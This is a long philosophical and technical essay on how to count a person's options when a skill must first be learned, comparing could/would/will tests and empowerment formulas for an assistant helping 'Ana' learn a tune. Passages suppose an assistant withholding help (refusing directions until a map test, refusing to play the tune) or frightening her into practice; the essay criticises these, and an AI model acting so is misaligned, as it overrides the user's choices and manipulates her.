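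Carter's solution is to treat space and time as if they came in small units. Garnett objects that this makes the arithmetic possible without explaining what it measures, or why the units should be one size rather than another. Garnett prefers to set the units by how precisely the person can control their actions. No one can move an arm along a path specified down to the last particle, so no one is free to do so. The count should include the most precise actions that the person could succeed in if they tried, but nothing more precise.

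Suppose Ana can strike any of eight keys within the half-second she intends, while a pianist can strike any of them within the intended twentieth of a second. Over two seconds, Ana has 4 intervals and 8 keys, so she can play 32 different single notes on purpose. The pianist has 40 intervals and can play 320. Counting physically possible movements would miss this difference, because those movements are the same for both people. Garnett's method includes the difference, and Ana's total would rise with each improvement in her timing.

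Defenders of the narrower view reply that it is useful to distinguish being unable from being stopped. S. I. Benn thought that the purpose of talking about freedom is to make complaints, which make sense only if some responsible person might have arranged things differently. Garnett accepts that people use the concept for this purpose but denies that it is the only one. But most current defenders of the narrower view, including Carter, accept that ignorance and incompetence can limit freedom when other people are responsible for them in the right way. Ana's inability might count as a lack of freedom if her brother had hidden her keyboard for years so that she would never learn, but not if she had simply never been interested.

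In *Freedom and Money*, G. A. Cohen (not the Joshua Cohen of the science teacher example) argues that poverty limits freedom, without deciding whether inability does. He grants, for the sake of argument, that only interference by other people makes someone unfree. A woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow is still unfree to go, because the conductor will put her off the train, though she is able to board it and sit down. Money removes this interference, so it gives people freedom even in the narrow sense.

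A skill differs from money in this respect. Ana could learn the tune without removing any interference, because no one was going to stop her. Cohen's argument therefore doesn't show that her lack of skill makes her unfree. Cohen says that illness and ignorance are a different matter, to be dealt with elsewhere.

The choice of word matters less for an assistant than in politics. Berlin, Carter, Garnett and Cohen could all agree that nobody is stopping Ana and that she would fail if she tried tonight. An option is an outcome that a person can bring about, so the relevant fact is that she would fail. Benn's concern with complaints matters when someone has to decide whom to blame for her inability, but an assistant can start teaching her without deciding that.

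### The option to learn

A person who can learn a skill is better placed than a person who can't. The distinctions so far seem to miss this, since they mostly support giving an unlearned skill no weight. A person may also be very close to having an ability they lack. Kenny quotes a letter in which Descartes says that one can learn in a single day to name every number in the infinite series. Someone about to start that lesson can name hardly any numbers, but it would be strange to treat them like someone who will never be able to count.

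A good reply is that Ana has an option tonight to learn the tune, which is different from an option to play it. She can start practising this evening, and a person with no keyboard cannot. A measure can therefore count Ana as better off than that person without counting her as already able to play.

The reply also keeps the list of options from growing without end. Suppose Ana couldn't yet learn the tune because she had never managed to practise anything regularly, but could acquire that habit, perhaps after learning to plan her evenings. If learnable skills counted as options, it would be hard to explain why skills she could learn only after learning something else should not. Under the reply, the list includes only what she can do now, which is to start planning her evenings.

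However, the value of an option to learn depends on how likely the learning is to succeed. Suppose Ana's neighbour also has a keyboard and free evenings, but has nerve damage that would make practice useless. Both can practise tonight. Ana is better placed only because her practice would probably lead to her playing the tune. Listing "practise" as an option for each of them would not capture that difference, so a measure of their options must also include an estimate of how likely practice is to work. It is right to class Ana's advantage as an option to learn, but someone still has to decide how much it is worth.

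It would also be a mistake to count the option to learn and then count the tune at the party as a separate extra. Garnett makes a similar point about darts. Hitting the bull's eye entails hitting the board, so counting both would count the same freedom twice. Garnett's remedy for a related problem is to count whole plans. One can easily be in Hyde Park at one exact thousandth of a second, but only as part of a plan that involves being there for several seconds. By the same reasoning, playing at the party is open to Ana only as part of a plan that includes weeks of practice, and the plan is the thing to count. (Garnett leaves questions about dates aside, so this goes a little beyond the paper. Whether a plan should count if she would never carry it out is a further question.)

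Even when the plan is certain to work, it does not give Ana everything a pianist has. Suppose her grandmother will name a tune at the party from a list of 20. A pianist who knows all 20 can play whichever one her grandmother names. Ana could learn any tune on the list, but she has time for only one and has to choose it weeks in advance. She could therefore play each of the tunes at the party, depending on which one she learns. But if her grandmother is equally likely to name any of them, Ana has a one-in-twenty chance of being able to play the one requested.

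## Whether an option counts if the person would never practise

Ana's plan to practise for six weeks and then play at the party is open to her and would probably work. But she may never carry it out, because most evenings she looks at the keyboard and picks up her phone instead. Anyone designing a measure of her options has to decide whether to count such a plan.

### Could, would and will

The designer might use at least three tests. Under the *could* test, a learnable skill counts if the person can take every step that leads to it. Under the *would-if-wanted* test, it counts if she would take those steps, supposing she wanted the result. Under the *will* test, it counts only if she will take them given what she wants now.

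Suppose that six weeks of regular practice would give Ana a 90% chance of learning the tune. If tonight she really wanted to play it at the party, there would be a 60% chance that she would practise for the full six weeks, because she tends to lose heart in the second week. In fact she only mildly wants to play it, and the chance that she will practise that long is 10%. The could test then gives the tune a credit of 0.9, the would-if-wanted test gives it 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the will test gives it 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The same facts about Ana therefore produce credits that differ by up to a factor of ten.

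According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the philosopher Holly Goldman defended something like the could test and later replaced it with something like the would-if-wanted test. On her earlier account, a person is able to do something later if she can take a first step now, will be able to take the next step once she has taken the first, and so on up to the act itself. Ana passes, since she can practise tonight, and once she has, she can practise tomorrow. Goldman gave up this account because of cases where nothing the person could intend now would lead her to do the act. Telling her to do it is then pointless, because she can't use the instruction. On the replacement account, a person is able to do something later if she would do it, supposing she now wanted to do it then.

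A lot then depends on how long a wish lasts. If Ana's wish to play stayed strong for six weeks, she would probably keep practising until the party, but the wish she has tonight may be gone by Thursday.

Another worry is that Ana can't intend tonight to do everything that learning involves, because she hasn't yet looked at most of the music. Douglas Portmore has a good answer to a similar worry about doctorates. A student can't yet intend to write about an idea she hasn't studied, but she can intend to start the doctorate. If starting would lead to the degree, then the degree is within her control.

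The will test looks odd as an account of options, because a trained pianist who has lost interest in music will not play at the party either, yet she plainly has the option. A designer can avoid this result by applying the test to practising instead of playing. The tune would then count if Ana is going to acquire the skill, whether or not she uses it. This is the only version of the will test worth considering, and it produced the 0.09.

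### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether to judge a person's present choices by what she could do later or by what she would do. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in a 1986 paper. In Baker's version, in *Knowing Yourself*, a friend's publisher or journal wants a review of the friend's new book, and the professor could write the best one. If he accepts, however, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review at all, which is the worst outcome. Nothing would force him to delay, so he could write the review after accepting, but he would not.

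Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists say he ought to decline, because the outcome would actually be better if he declined than if he accepted.

Ana faces the same choice if her cousin asks whether to put her on the party programme. It would be best if she agreed, practised and played. If she says no, the cousin will ask an uncle who plays the accordion passably. If she says yes and doesn't practise, there will be an awkward silence after the cake.

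The two sides can agree about everything Ana is able to do. According to the encyclopedia, they disagree about which of those things are relevant to what she ought to do now. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter separate the question of how to evaluate an option from the question of which options to consider. Their actualism answers only the first. A designer could separate the two questions too, since an actualist about whether Ana should put her name down can still count the tune among the things open to her.

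The main objection to possibilism is that it can recommend a choice that everyone expects to end in disaster. If the professor follows the advice and accepts, the book goes unreviewed, and the advice would be the same if the consequences were far worse. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline if he won't write. This is a fair reply, but in making it they concede that his future failure matters to what he should do.

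Woodard's *What's wrong with possibilism* supports the objection with a case that affects only the chooser's own interests. Smith could buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if he bought the ticket, he wouldn't board. It is hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether he should buy it. Most people would say the same about whether Ana should buy an expensive course of piano lessons if she would never practise.

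Actualism seems to excuse people from obligations because of their own faults. The professor escapes an obligation to his friend merely because he is the sort of person who wouldn't meet it. The encyclopedia gives a much more disturbing case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he should kill one, although he is able to kill nobody.

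Jackson and Pargetter reply that the professor ought to decline, but also ought to accept and then write. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer to the apparent conflict between these obligations. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted, so if he did accept and write, the obligation to decline would disappear. He is therefore not excused from doing the best he can. Strangely, their view implies that he ought to accept-and-write, but that it is false that he ought to accept.

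Possibilism can also be too lenient. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who could give his spare income to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading moral philosophy, but will give only if he reads. Possibilism permits the video games because both evenings are compatible with the best outcome. Similarly, Ana could start practising tonight or tomorrow and still have plenty of time. If she will in fact start tonight or never, a possibilist has to say that another evening on her phone is fine, while an actualist can say that she should practise tonight.

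Baker thinks both views have absurd consequences because the ordinary picture of the self is inconsistent. People treat their future conduct as something they control and also as something they have to plan around. That may be right, but an assistant doesn't need a better picture of the self, because Ana's future conduct isn't its own.

Woodard points out that the only predictions possibilists ignore are those about the chooser's own later acts. When somebody else's response matters, they consider how that person would respond, as actualists do. Since Ana is a different person from the assistant, both camps would have it predict whether she will turn up before it prepares six weeks of lessons, even if they disagree about whether she ought to turn up.

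Advice is a more awkward case. Some possibilists say that a friend should tell Procrastinate to decline, although he ought to accept, because that advice would have the best result. Fred Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what adults say. If lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell the child to turn right. An assistant that reasoned this way would tell Ana that the tune was beyond her whenever it expected her to give up. An assistant could instead tell her truthfully that she is able to learn the tune but has stopped in the second week every time so far.

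### How hard it would be for her

Some of the causes of Ana's 10% may have little to do with what she wants. Theories of equal opportunity help here because they have to separate people's choices from the obstacles they face. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, defines an opportunity as "a chance of getting a good if one seeks it," which is close to the would-if-wanted test.

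Arneson imagines a decision tree showing every life a person could lead, depending on her choices. Two people with equivalent trees may still have unequal opportunities, because one is less aware of her options, chooses among them less well or finds it harder to persist. Arneson therefore requires their options to be *effectively* equivalent. This holds if the two are equally good at negotiating their options, if better options exactly make up for one person's weaker abilities, or if she is responsible for those weaker abilities. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson distinguishes the ability to choose sensibly from the ability to follow the choice through, which includes resisting temptation.

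Ana has trouble following through. Suppose a colleague has the same keyboard and the same free evenings but more willpower. The could test treats them alike. Unless Ana is to blame for her lack of willpower, Arneson would distinguish between them and allow for extra help to make up the difference. That help might be ten-minute lessons, or a friend who rings on Sundays to ask how it is going.

In an essay for Boston Review, the economist John Roemer divides the causes of what people do into circumstances beyond their control and autonomous choices. He sorts people into groups with similar circumstances and compares each person only with others in the same group. His main example is smoking. If every sixty-year-old steelworker had smoked for thirty years, abstaining would not have been accessible to a steelworker, since some choices can be "effectively, even if not physically, barred."

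Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, measures effort by a person's rank within their group. This measure is easy to apply to practice. Suppose, with figures in the same proportions as Roemer's own, that the tune takes 20 hours to learn. Of the people who take it up, those with free evenings practise for between 20 and 40 hours before the party, and those with two jobs for between 5 and 25, with each group spread evenly over its range. Everyone with free evenings learns the tune, but only a quarter of the people with two jobs do.

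| | Free evenings | Two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Range of practice | 20–40 hours | 5–25 hours |
| Practice by the median person | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Share who reach 20 hours | 100% | 25% |
| Rank of someone who practises 25 hours | 25th centile | top of the group |

By Roemer's measure, the median people in the two groups have tried equally hard, although only one of them can play the tune. Practising for 25 hours counts as an exceptional effort in one group and a rather feeble one in the other.

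The measure is reliable only if the grouping is. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer accepts that anything the researcher fails to record as a circumstance looks like effort. If Ana has two jobs and a sick parent, but the researcher knows only about the jobs, she will look lazy.

We can now say when poverty, lack of time or discouragement makes a learnable skill unavailable. Lack of time is the simplest case. If Ana has five free hours before the party, she can't fit in twenty hours of practice, so the tune fails even the could test. If she could find the hours only by sleeping less, the tune passes that test, but few people would give up that much sleep. Arneson's version of equal opportunity for resources can account for such sacrifices because it compares how much effort people need to reach a good, such as crossing a street or trekking across a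 desert. Poverty can make learning the tune impossible if it leaves Ana without a keyboard, or possible only with great effort if it leaves her working long shifts.

A discouraged person can still take every step towards learning a skill. Suppose a teacher told Ana when she was eight that she was tone-deaf, and she still believes it. She could still practise, and would probably succeed. It would be wrong to say she can't learn the tune, but a credit of 0.9 wouldn't reflect her main obstacle. The would-if-wanted test is better here, because her credit would be low for as long as the belief made her give up and would rise once somebody corrected it.

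Asking whose fault these cases are seems unlikely to settle them. A contributor to a Boston Review (2023) forum on equality thinks that people are responsible for almost none of the ways in which they do worse than others, and *Beyond Choice* (2023), from the same forum, holds that it is never fully plausible to attribute where people end up to free choice. If they are right, Ana isn't to blame for her discouragement. That may give her a better claim to help, but it doesn't show that the tune is unavailable to her.

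For an assistant, why a person would not practise matters more than whether she is at fault. Ana could have a will-test credit of 0.09 because she works two jobs, because she believes she is tone-deaf or because she would rather spend her evenings with friends. If she is busy with her jobs, taking over some of her chores would help. If she believes she is tone-deaf, an honest hearing test might help. If she prefers to see her friends, there may be nothing to fix.

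### If Ana would rather not learn

Suppose Ana has thought about it and decided not to learn. She likes the tune, but she is happy for an assistant to play it and has other plans for her evenings. Playing the tune is still one of her options under the would-if-wanted test, since not wanting to learn doesn't change what she would do if she wanted to. Under the will test it is not an option, so her decision is treated the same way as an inability. Baker makes much the same complaint about letting predictions settle what a person may do, because doing so rules out "options we really are free to take."

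Declining to learn a skill does differ from declining to use one. Someone who is fasting can eat tomorrow, but if Ana declines to practise until the last week, she can't then change her mind and play at the party. Respecting her choice therefore means letting some of her options lapse, which an assistant designed to widen them might not readily do.

The best reason to respect it is that a capability may be worth nothing to the person who has it. Arneson gives the example of being able to scratch a neighbour's dog at the exact moment of its greatest daily itch, and asks how such a capability could be called valuable if the person who has it, after careful thought, cares nothing for it. Lessons also take up evenings that Ana does value. In another of Arneson's examples, someone is choosing a birthday present for a person who would be better off loving poetry but whose taste for cheap thrills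 will never change. If the present is meant to make this person's life go better, it should probably be a bottle of jug wine and not a volume of Shelley.

There are still reasons to teach someone who isn't keen. Ana may want the skill later, when she has less time to learn it or less help. She may also need it if the assistant fails. That hardly matters for a party tune, but it does if she relies on an assistant to find her way in the mountains. If the battery dies in fog, she will need to read a map, and it will be too late to learn.

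This safety argument doesn't have to override Ana's values. Arneson counts the preferences a person would have after calm deliberation with full information. Ana's refusal of map-reading lessons is good evidence of those preferences only if she knew how often batteries die in the cold and still preferred to rely on one.

Arneson adds in a footnote that developing and using various capacities may be part of how people form healthy preferences. Ana has never played anything, so she may be in no position to say that she wouldn't enjoy it. This is a decent argument for offering her one trial lesson, but nobody has tried most things, and the same argument would support lessons in all of them.

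Her indifference might also come from her upbringing. Roemer imagines a child from a poor home without books who grows up seeing no value in education and regards this as part of who he is. On Roemer's reading, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would hold him responsible for this preference because he identifies with it. Roemer disagrees and would have society compensate him for the low income that follows. One can accept Roemer's view of upbringing, and compensate an adult for its effects, without wanting to force him to take lessons.

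The paternalism objection is that an assistant should not override an adult's decision for her own good. How serious the objection is depends on what the assistant does. Arneson notes that guardrails and warning signs at cliff edges do nothing for careful visitors but may prevent some injuries to careless ones. Compulsory pension saving and bans on dangerous drugs also help people who would choose badly, but by restricting choice. Showing Ana the route on a map while giving her directions is like a warning sign. Refusing to give directions until she passes a map-reading test is more like a ban. It is arguably worse than a ban, because a legislature debates its bans in public, while Ana might never learn why the directions had stopped.

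So an assistant should probably offer Ana the map lessons, explain the risk plainly, and accept her decision if she declines. Insisting would be much easier to defend if she were leading schoolchildren across the same mountain, but the reason would then be the children's safety rather than her own good.

### When the assistant changes the odds

Ana's chance of practising for the full six weeks is 10% if the assistant plays the tune whenever she asks. Suppose friendly reminders would raise that chance to 30%, and refusing to play would raise it to 40%. Her credit under the will test would rise from 0.09 to 0.27 with the reminders or 0.36 with the refusal, while her credit under the could test would stay at 0.9. An assistant that tried only to raise her will-test credit would refuse to play, or frighten her if that worked better.

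Portmore's condition would rule out frightening Ana into practising, because it excludes acts that a person could secure only through an attitude she ought not to have. Doug, for example, can make sure at two o'clock that he eats a healthy dinner at six only by coming to believe, irrationally, that his life depends on it. Portmore holds that Doug therefore has no obligation at two o'clock to eat the healthy dinner. Similarly, if Ana would practise only because an assistant had convinced her that her family would otherwise despise her, that practice shouldn't count in favour of convincing her. Telling her truthfully that most beginners struggle in the second week would easily meet the condition.

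Making help scarce doesn't have to involve a false belief, so Portmore's condition doesn't exclude it. But unlike reminders, it takes away something Ana had before. While the assistant refuses, her family can't hear the tune unless she learns it, and there is a 60% chance that she won't finish the practice.

Scarcity looks much better if Ana asks for it. Baker remarks that someone who often overeats shouldn't keep junk food in the house, and treats this kind of self-management as an ordinary part of practical reasoning. Ana might know that she will never practise while the assistant is willing to play, and so tell it on Sunday to refuse until the party. If she then asks for the tune on Thursday, the assistant has to go against either her earlier instruction or her new request. They could agree beforehand on how she can cancel the instruction, perhaps with a day's delay.

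A designer who uses the will test also has to specify how the assistant will behave while Ana decides whether to practise. Baker asks whether Procrastinate may treat his own delay as a fixed part of his situation when he could presumably stop delaying. The same doubt applies to an assistant that plays the tune every evening and gives it almost no credit as one of Ana's options because she never practises. The assistant's playing may be part of the reason she doesn't practise.

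## How measures of empowerment treat skill

Every formula for empowerment assigns Ana's tune a value, which may be zero. That value depends on choices that can look like technical details, such as what the designer counts as an action.

### The keyboard as a channel

In the measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced, a person's surroundings are like a communication channel. Actions go in at one end, and a later state of the world comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information that the actions could carry about what happens later:

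E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is the action, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action, such as an equal chance for every key. The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about S′. When each action always has the same result, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results, so eight keys that each reliably produce a different result would give 3 bits per press.

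Ana's fingers do fail. Suppose she aims at one of eight keys and hits it with probability p, and her errors fall evenly on the other seven. The best mix is then to aim at every key equally often, and the capacity in bits per press is

3 − h(p) − (1 − p) × log₂ 7.

The term h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether she hits the right key. The last term is the uncertainty about which wrong key she hits when she misses. If she hits the right key 60% of the time, the capacity is 3 − 0.97 − 1.12, or about 0.91 bits. At 99%, it is about 2.89 bits.

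| Chance of hitting the intended key | Bits per press | Chance of getting all 25 notes of the tune right |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (pure chance) | 0 | 1 in 38 billion trillion |
| 60% | 0.91 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 7% |
| 99% | 2.89 | 78% |
| 100% | 3 | 100% |

Capacity rises with skill, but not in proportion to the chance of playing a tune perfectly. Between 90% and 99% accuracy, capacity grows by little more than a quarter, while the chance of a perfect performance grows about elevenfold. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that capacity describes coding over many repeated uses. At 60% accuracy, 25 presses have a capacity of about 22.7 bits, equivalent to over six million distinguishable sequences. But Ana could get close to that rate only over long stretches, with sequences different enough to be told apart despite a few wrong notes. Her tune is one fixed sequence, so she can't replace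 it with another that is easier to recognize despite mistakes.

All of these figures take the key Ana *aims at* as her action. A designer could just as well use the key she *presses*. The channel would then have no errors, so each press would carry 3 bits and 25 presses would carry 75 bits, enough to distinguish all 8^25 possible sequences. The tune is one of these sequences, so it would count fully as an option before she had practised at all. Her wrong notes would be treated as bad choices of action, and the calculation replaces her choices with the best possible ones. Her clumsiness therefore lowers her empowerment only if the designer models it as errors in the channel rather than as bad decisions.

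When the channel includes errors, capacity does roughly what Garnett wanted from a count of freedoms, because it ignores differences too fine for the person to control. Without errors, the count can grow without limit. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a world with continuous states, a position can have unlimited empowerment and still give an agent almost no ability to adapt to a new task. If Ana could press a key with infinitely many slightly different forces, and the measure counted each one, she would have unlimited empowerment even if she couldn't play anything.

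Even with the errors in the right place, capacity leaves out an important part of skill: knowing what each action does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an observation by Siddharth Reddy and others that randomly reassigning the keys of a control interface does not change how much information passes from the user's commands to the next state. If someone rewired Ana's keyboard so that each key sounded another key's note, an accurate pianist would still have 3 bits per press, because every key would still have its own note. But the pianist could not play the tune until they had learned the new layout.

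*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. A pianist who knows that the keys have changed, but not how, would expect any note from any key and so have no subjective empowerment at the next press. Trying each key once would restore all 3 bits, and the paper shows that subjective empowerment increases as an agent explores. A pianist who hadn't noticed the rewiring would also score 3 bits, because they would wrongly believe that the keys still played their old notes. For Ana, learning the layout would be only a start, since it would not improve her aim.

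### How far ahead the measure looks

No one can learn a skill in a single key press. To account for practice, a designer can use a learner model, in which Ana's skill is part of the state, and measure empowerment over a longer period.

Suppose she can already do any of four things at the party: bake a cake, tell a story, organise a game, or just sit with the guests. Learning the tune takes 50 steps of practice, which we assume for now always works. With a horizon of 20 steps, no sequence of actions ends with her playing it, so she has four outcomes and 2 bits of empowerment. With a horizon of 60 steps, she has five outcomes and 2.32 bits. Under the 20-step horizon, the tune adds nothing to her empowerment until she has practised for 30 steps, when the remaining practice fits inside the horizon and the tune immediately counts in full. In a model where her skills are fixed and she can't play,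 the tune would not count at any horizon.

Over a long horizon, empowerment counts the tune among Ana's options to the extent that the best practice plan would enable her to play it, even if she would spend the time on her phone instead. This is the *could* test, because the maximum is taken over everything she might do, however unlikely she is to do it.

If practice might fail, the credit for the tune depends on what happens when it does. Suppose practice works with probability 0.8, and Ana just sits with the guests if it fails. Practising and not bothering then sometimes lead to the same result, and the capacity is 2.18 bits. That is equivalent to 4.53 certain outcomes, so the tune adds 0.53 of an outcome. If she instead gets up after failing to learn it, plays a string of wrong notes and sits down, an onlooker could always tell that she had tried. The five plans then remain perfectly distinguishable,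 and the capacity is the full 2.32 bits. This would be true even if practice worked one time in a hundred, because capacity measures how well the results identify what someone did, and a distinctive failure identifies it as well as a success does.

It also matters whether a learner can respond to mistakes as she practises. The standard calculation, which Du and colleagues also give, fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so she could not choose to repeat a bar of music after playing it wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version in which each action may depend on what has happened so far. This version seems much better suited to practice and never gives a lower figure than the standard one.

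If the state includes skill and the measure counts every difference between states, Ana's level of practice is itself an outcome. Within 20 steps she could practise anywhere from 0 to 20 times, giving 21 possible levels, or 4.4 bits, which is more than the tune and the four other contributions together. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in a survival game by counting only differences in what the agent was carrying. They left out health and hunger because an agent would otherwise gain empowerment from being able to make itself less healthy. A designer might likewise keep track of Ana's skill but count only what she can do with it, since few people would want the option of remaining unskilled to count.

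Over long horizons, capacity also includes much that is unrelated to the tune. Sixty presses at 60% accuracy carry about 54 bits, so the extra 0.32 bits from learning the tune are tiny by comparison. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four goals and three time steps. Under one setting of a machine, the person can reach any of the four goals but can't move any of the machine's seven switches. Under the other, the switches work but every goal is out of reach. The setting with working switches scores 9 bits, because at each step the person can flip any one switch or none. The setting with reachable goals scores only 3.7 bits, even though the person is certain to reach whichever goal they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random worlds in which every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. Even there, ranking situations by capacity agreed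 only moderately with ranking them by a measure that rises with the ability to reach goals (average correlation 0.58).

Some designers use a horizon without a sharp cutoff. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues look at the world at a random future moment, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 determines how far off that moment tends to be. The chance that it comes after Ana's 50 steps of practice is about 0.5% with a discount factor of 0.9, about 61% with 0.99, and 95% with 0.999. Her tune therefore counts for more as the factor rises, but somebody still has to choose the factor, and the theory of capacity doesn't determine how patient Ana is.

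### Random behaviour and actual behaviour

Capacity is hard to compute outside small simulations, and the shortcuts that researchers have used treat skill differently from the original.

Du and colleagues needed an estimate of empowerment that they could compute quickly enough to use while a person was playing a game. Their program starts from the current state, tries a few random action sequences and measures how spread out the end states are. If random actions lead to very different states, the person presumably has a lot of control. They acknowledge that this works only if noise is low and roughly the same everywhere.

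For Ana's keyboard, the shortcut gives the same result at every level of skill. If someone aims at random keys and the errors fall evenly, every key is equally likely to sound. The spread is therefore the same for the pianist, who hits the intended key 99% of the time, and for a person with no control, who hits it 12.5% of the time. True capacity would differ between them, because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know where the person was aiming.

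Random behaviour is also very unlikely to include enough practice. If Ana needs 50 steps of practice within 60, and a coin toss decides whether she practises or rests at each step, she will practise enough about once in 12 million tries. A program that samples ten such sequences would almost certainly not count the tune among her options, although the capacity over the same 60 steps counts it fully.

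Du and colleagues tested the shortcut with 20 people who played a difficult game of landing a spacecraft while a computer copilot shared the controls. They landed 33% of the time when the copilot's training had rewarded the spread of end states, and 17% when it had not. The better copilot mostly steadied the craft, but a copilot trained with too much weight on the spread would hover and never land. The researchers gave everyone 25 practice rounds first and varied the order of the two copilots, so that improvement with practice wouldn't distort the comparison. This was sensible for comparing copilots, but they treated learning as a distortion to control for. The percentages also don't measure how well anyone could have landed alone, because the copilot helped with every landing.

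*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al.) uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between what a person actually does and what happens later, summed over time with a discount. This is practical because an assistant can observe how someone behaves but not how a more capable version of them would. The tune should add little to Ana's effective empowerment while she rarely practises, so the measure is close to the *will* test.

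The match isn't exact, because mutual information depends on variety in behaviour. Suppose Ana makes a single decision, whether to practise for six weeks, and practice has a 90% chance of working. If she would practise 10% of the time, the mutual information between her decision and the outcome is 0.39 bits. It peaks at 0.76 bits when she practises a little under half the time. If she is so dedicated that she always practises, it is zero, because a decision that is certain carries no information. An estimate pooled over many people with different aims would avoid the zero, since some would practise and others wouldn't, but it would describe the group rather than Ana.

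*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a later paper on assistance, describes agents with greater mastery of their environment as having higher effective empowerment. It compares two agents in locked rooms, one of which has a key. According to the paper, the agent with the key has higher effective empowerment even if it chooses to stay. That seems right about what the agent could do, but if it never uses the key, its actual behaviour doesn't show that it could leave. The example therefore fits the best-case measure better than the effective one.

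Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on how well people do on average at getting what they want. The proof assumes that their wishes are spread evenly over all possible states and that some combination of human and assistant behaviour can reach every state. If one of those states is "Ana is playing the tune", the second assumption comes close to assuming that the tune is within her power. The experiments used only simulated people. In a kitchen game with a cramped layout, the new assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for one that acted at random and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. Du and colleagues' method also did worse than random on grids with five or more movable blocks.

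### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead of information. A goal in their 2026 paper is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted, such as all those in which Ana has played the tune. For each possible goal g they define a capability C, which is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is a discount factor γ times the capability expected one step later, or zero if the process ends without the goal. When reaching a goal takes a known number of steps, this comes to

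C = (probability of reaching the goal) × γ^(number of steps).

A person's power is then

I = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all possible goals,

where ζ is a number greater than 1 that gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably.

Unlike a plain horizon, this formula gives partial credit. Suppose the tune needs 100 steps, Ana would learn it with probability 0.8, γ is 0.99 and ζ is 2. Her capability is 0.8 × 0.99^100, or about 0.293, and its square is about 0.086. The unlearned tune therefore earns 0.086 of a certain option. If she also has four goals that she can reach for certain, her power is log₂ 4.086, or 2.03 bits, and it rises to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, once she can play. (This is slightly generous. The theory gives every goal not yet reached a capability below 1, on the ground that goals can become irrelevant with time. If each goal were one step away, both totals would fall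 by about 0.03 bits.)

Most of the reduction comes from the delay, which alone would leave a credit of 0.13, while the uncertainty alone would leave 0.64. In the table, the chance of success stays at 0.8 and the other numbers change.

| Steps needed to learn the tune | Credit with γ = 0.99 | Credit with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.086 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.011 | 0.43 |

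Changing the length of a time step can matter even more. If the designer switches from one-hour to ten-minute steps without adjusting γ, 100 steps become 600 and the credit drops from 0.086 to about four millionths.

The exponent ζ also affects how the measure values half-learned skills. Heitzig and Potham observed in 2025 that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. For the same reason, with ζ = 2, two tunes that Ana would get through half the time add 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the sum, while one tune that she can always play adds 1. They argue from symmetry for setting ζ at exactly 2. A person who can pick any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits of power, and with ζ = 2, a person who faces k equally likely outcomes and can't influence them has −log₂ k bits. This symmetry has no particular connection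 with how much a half-learned tune is worth to anyone.

Because the formula adds up alternative goals, it avoids one kind of double counting. In the earlier example, Ana has time to learn only four of 20 skills. If each goal is to learn one skill, and she would certainly succeed at whichever she chose, her power before discounting is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, rather than the 20 bits that come from treating the skills as independent. If each goal is instead to have one exact set of skills, she can reach only 6,196 of the 1,048,576 sets. The others add nothing, so her power is 12.6 bits. The formula is consistent in both cases, but the result depends heavily on how the designer writes the list of goals.

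### Who supplies the model of Ana

C is calculated as if Ana were pursuing the goal, so it is a form of the *would-if-wanted* test. It is a fairly generous form because her goal stays the same throughout the calculation. Even if she would lose interest by Thursday, the calculation has her pursuing the goal until the party, unless the designer includes her habit of losing interest in the model of her behaviour.

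The credit is very sensitive to that model, which the designer has to supply. The next table leaves out the discount and uses the earlier 90% chance that six weeks of practice would work. In the rows with missed evenings, Ana gives up for good the first time she misses one.

| Assumption about Ana if she had the goal | Chance that she plays the tune | Credit with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She can already press any sequence of keys without error | 1 | 1 |
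| She practises every evening | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| She has a 1.2% chance of missing each evening | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| She has a 5% chance of missing each evening | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| She can't play and never improves | 0 | 0 |

Raising the chance of a missed evening from 1.2% to 5% cuts the credit by a factor of 27. It would be hard to find out which figure was right by watching her. A first fortnight with no missed evenings would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, since its probability is 84% at a 1.2% chance of a miss and 49% at 5%.

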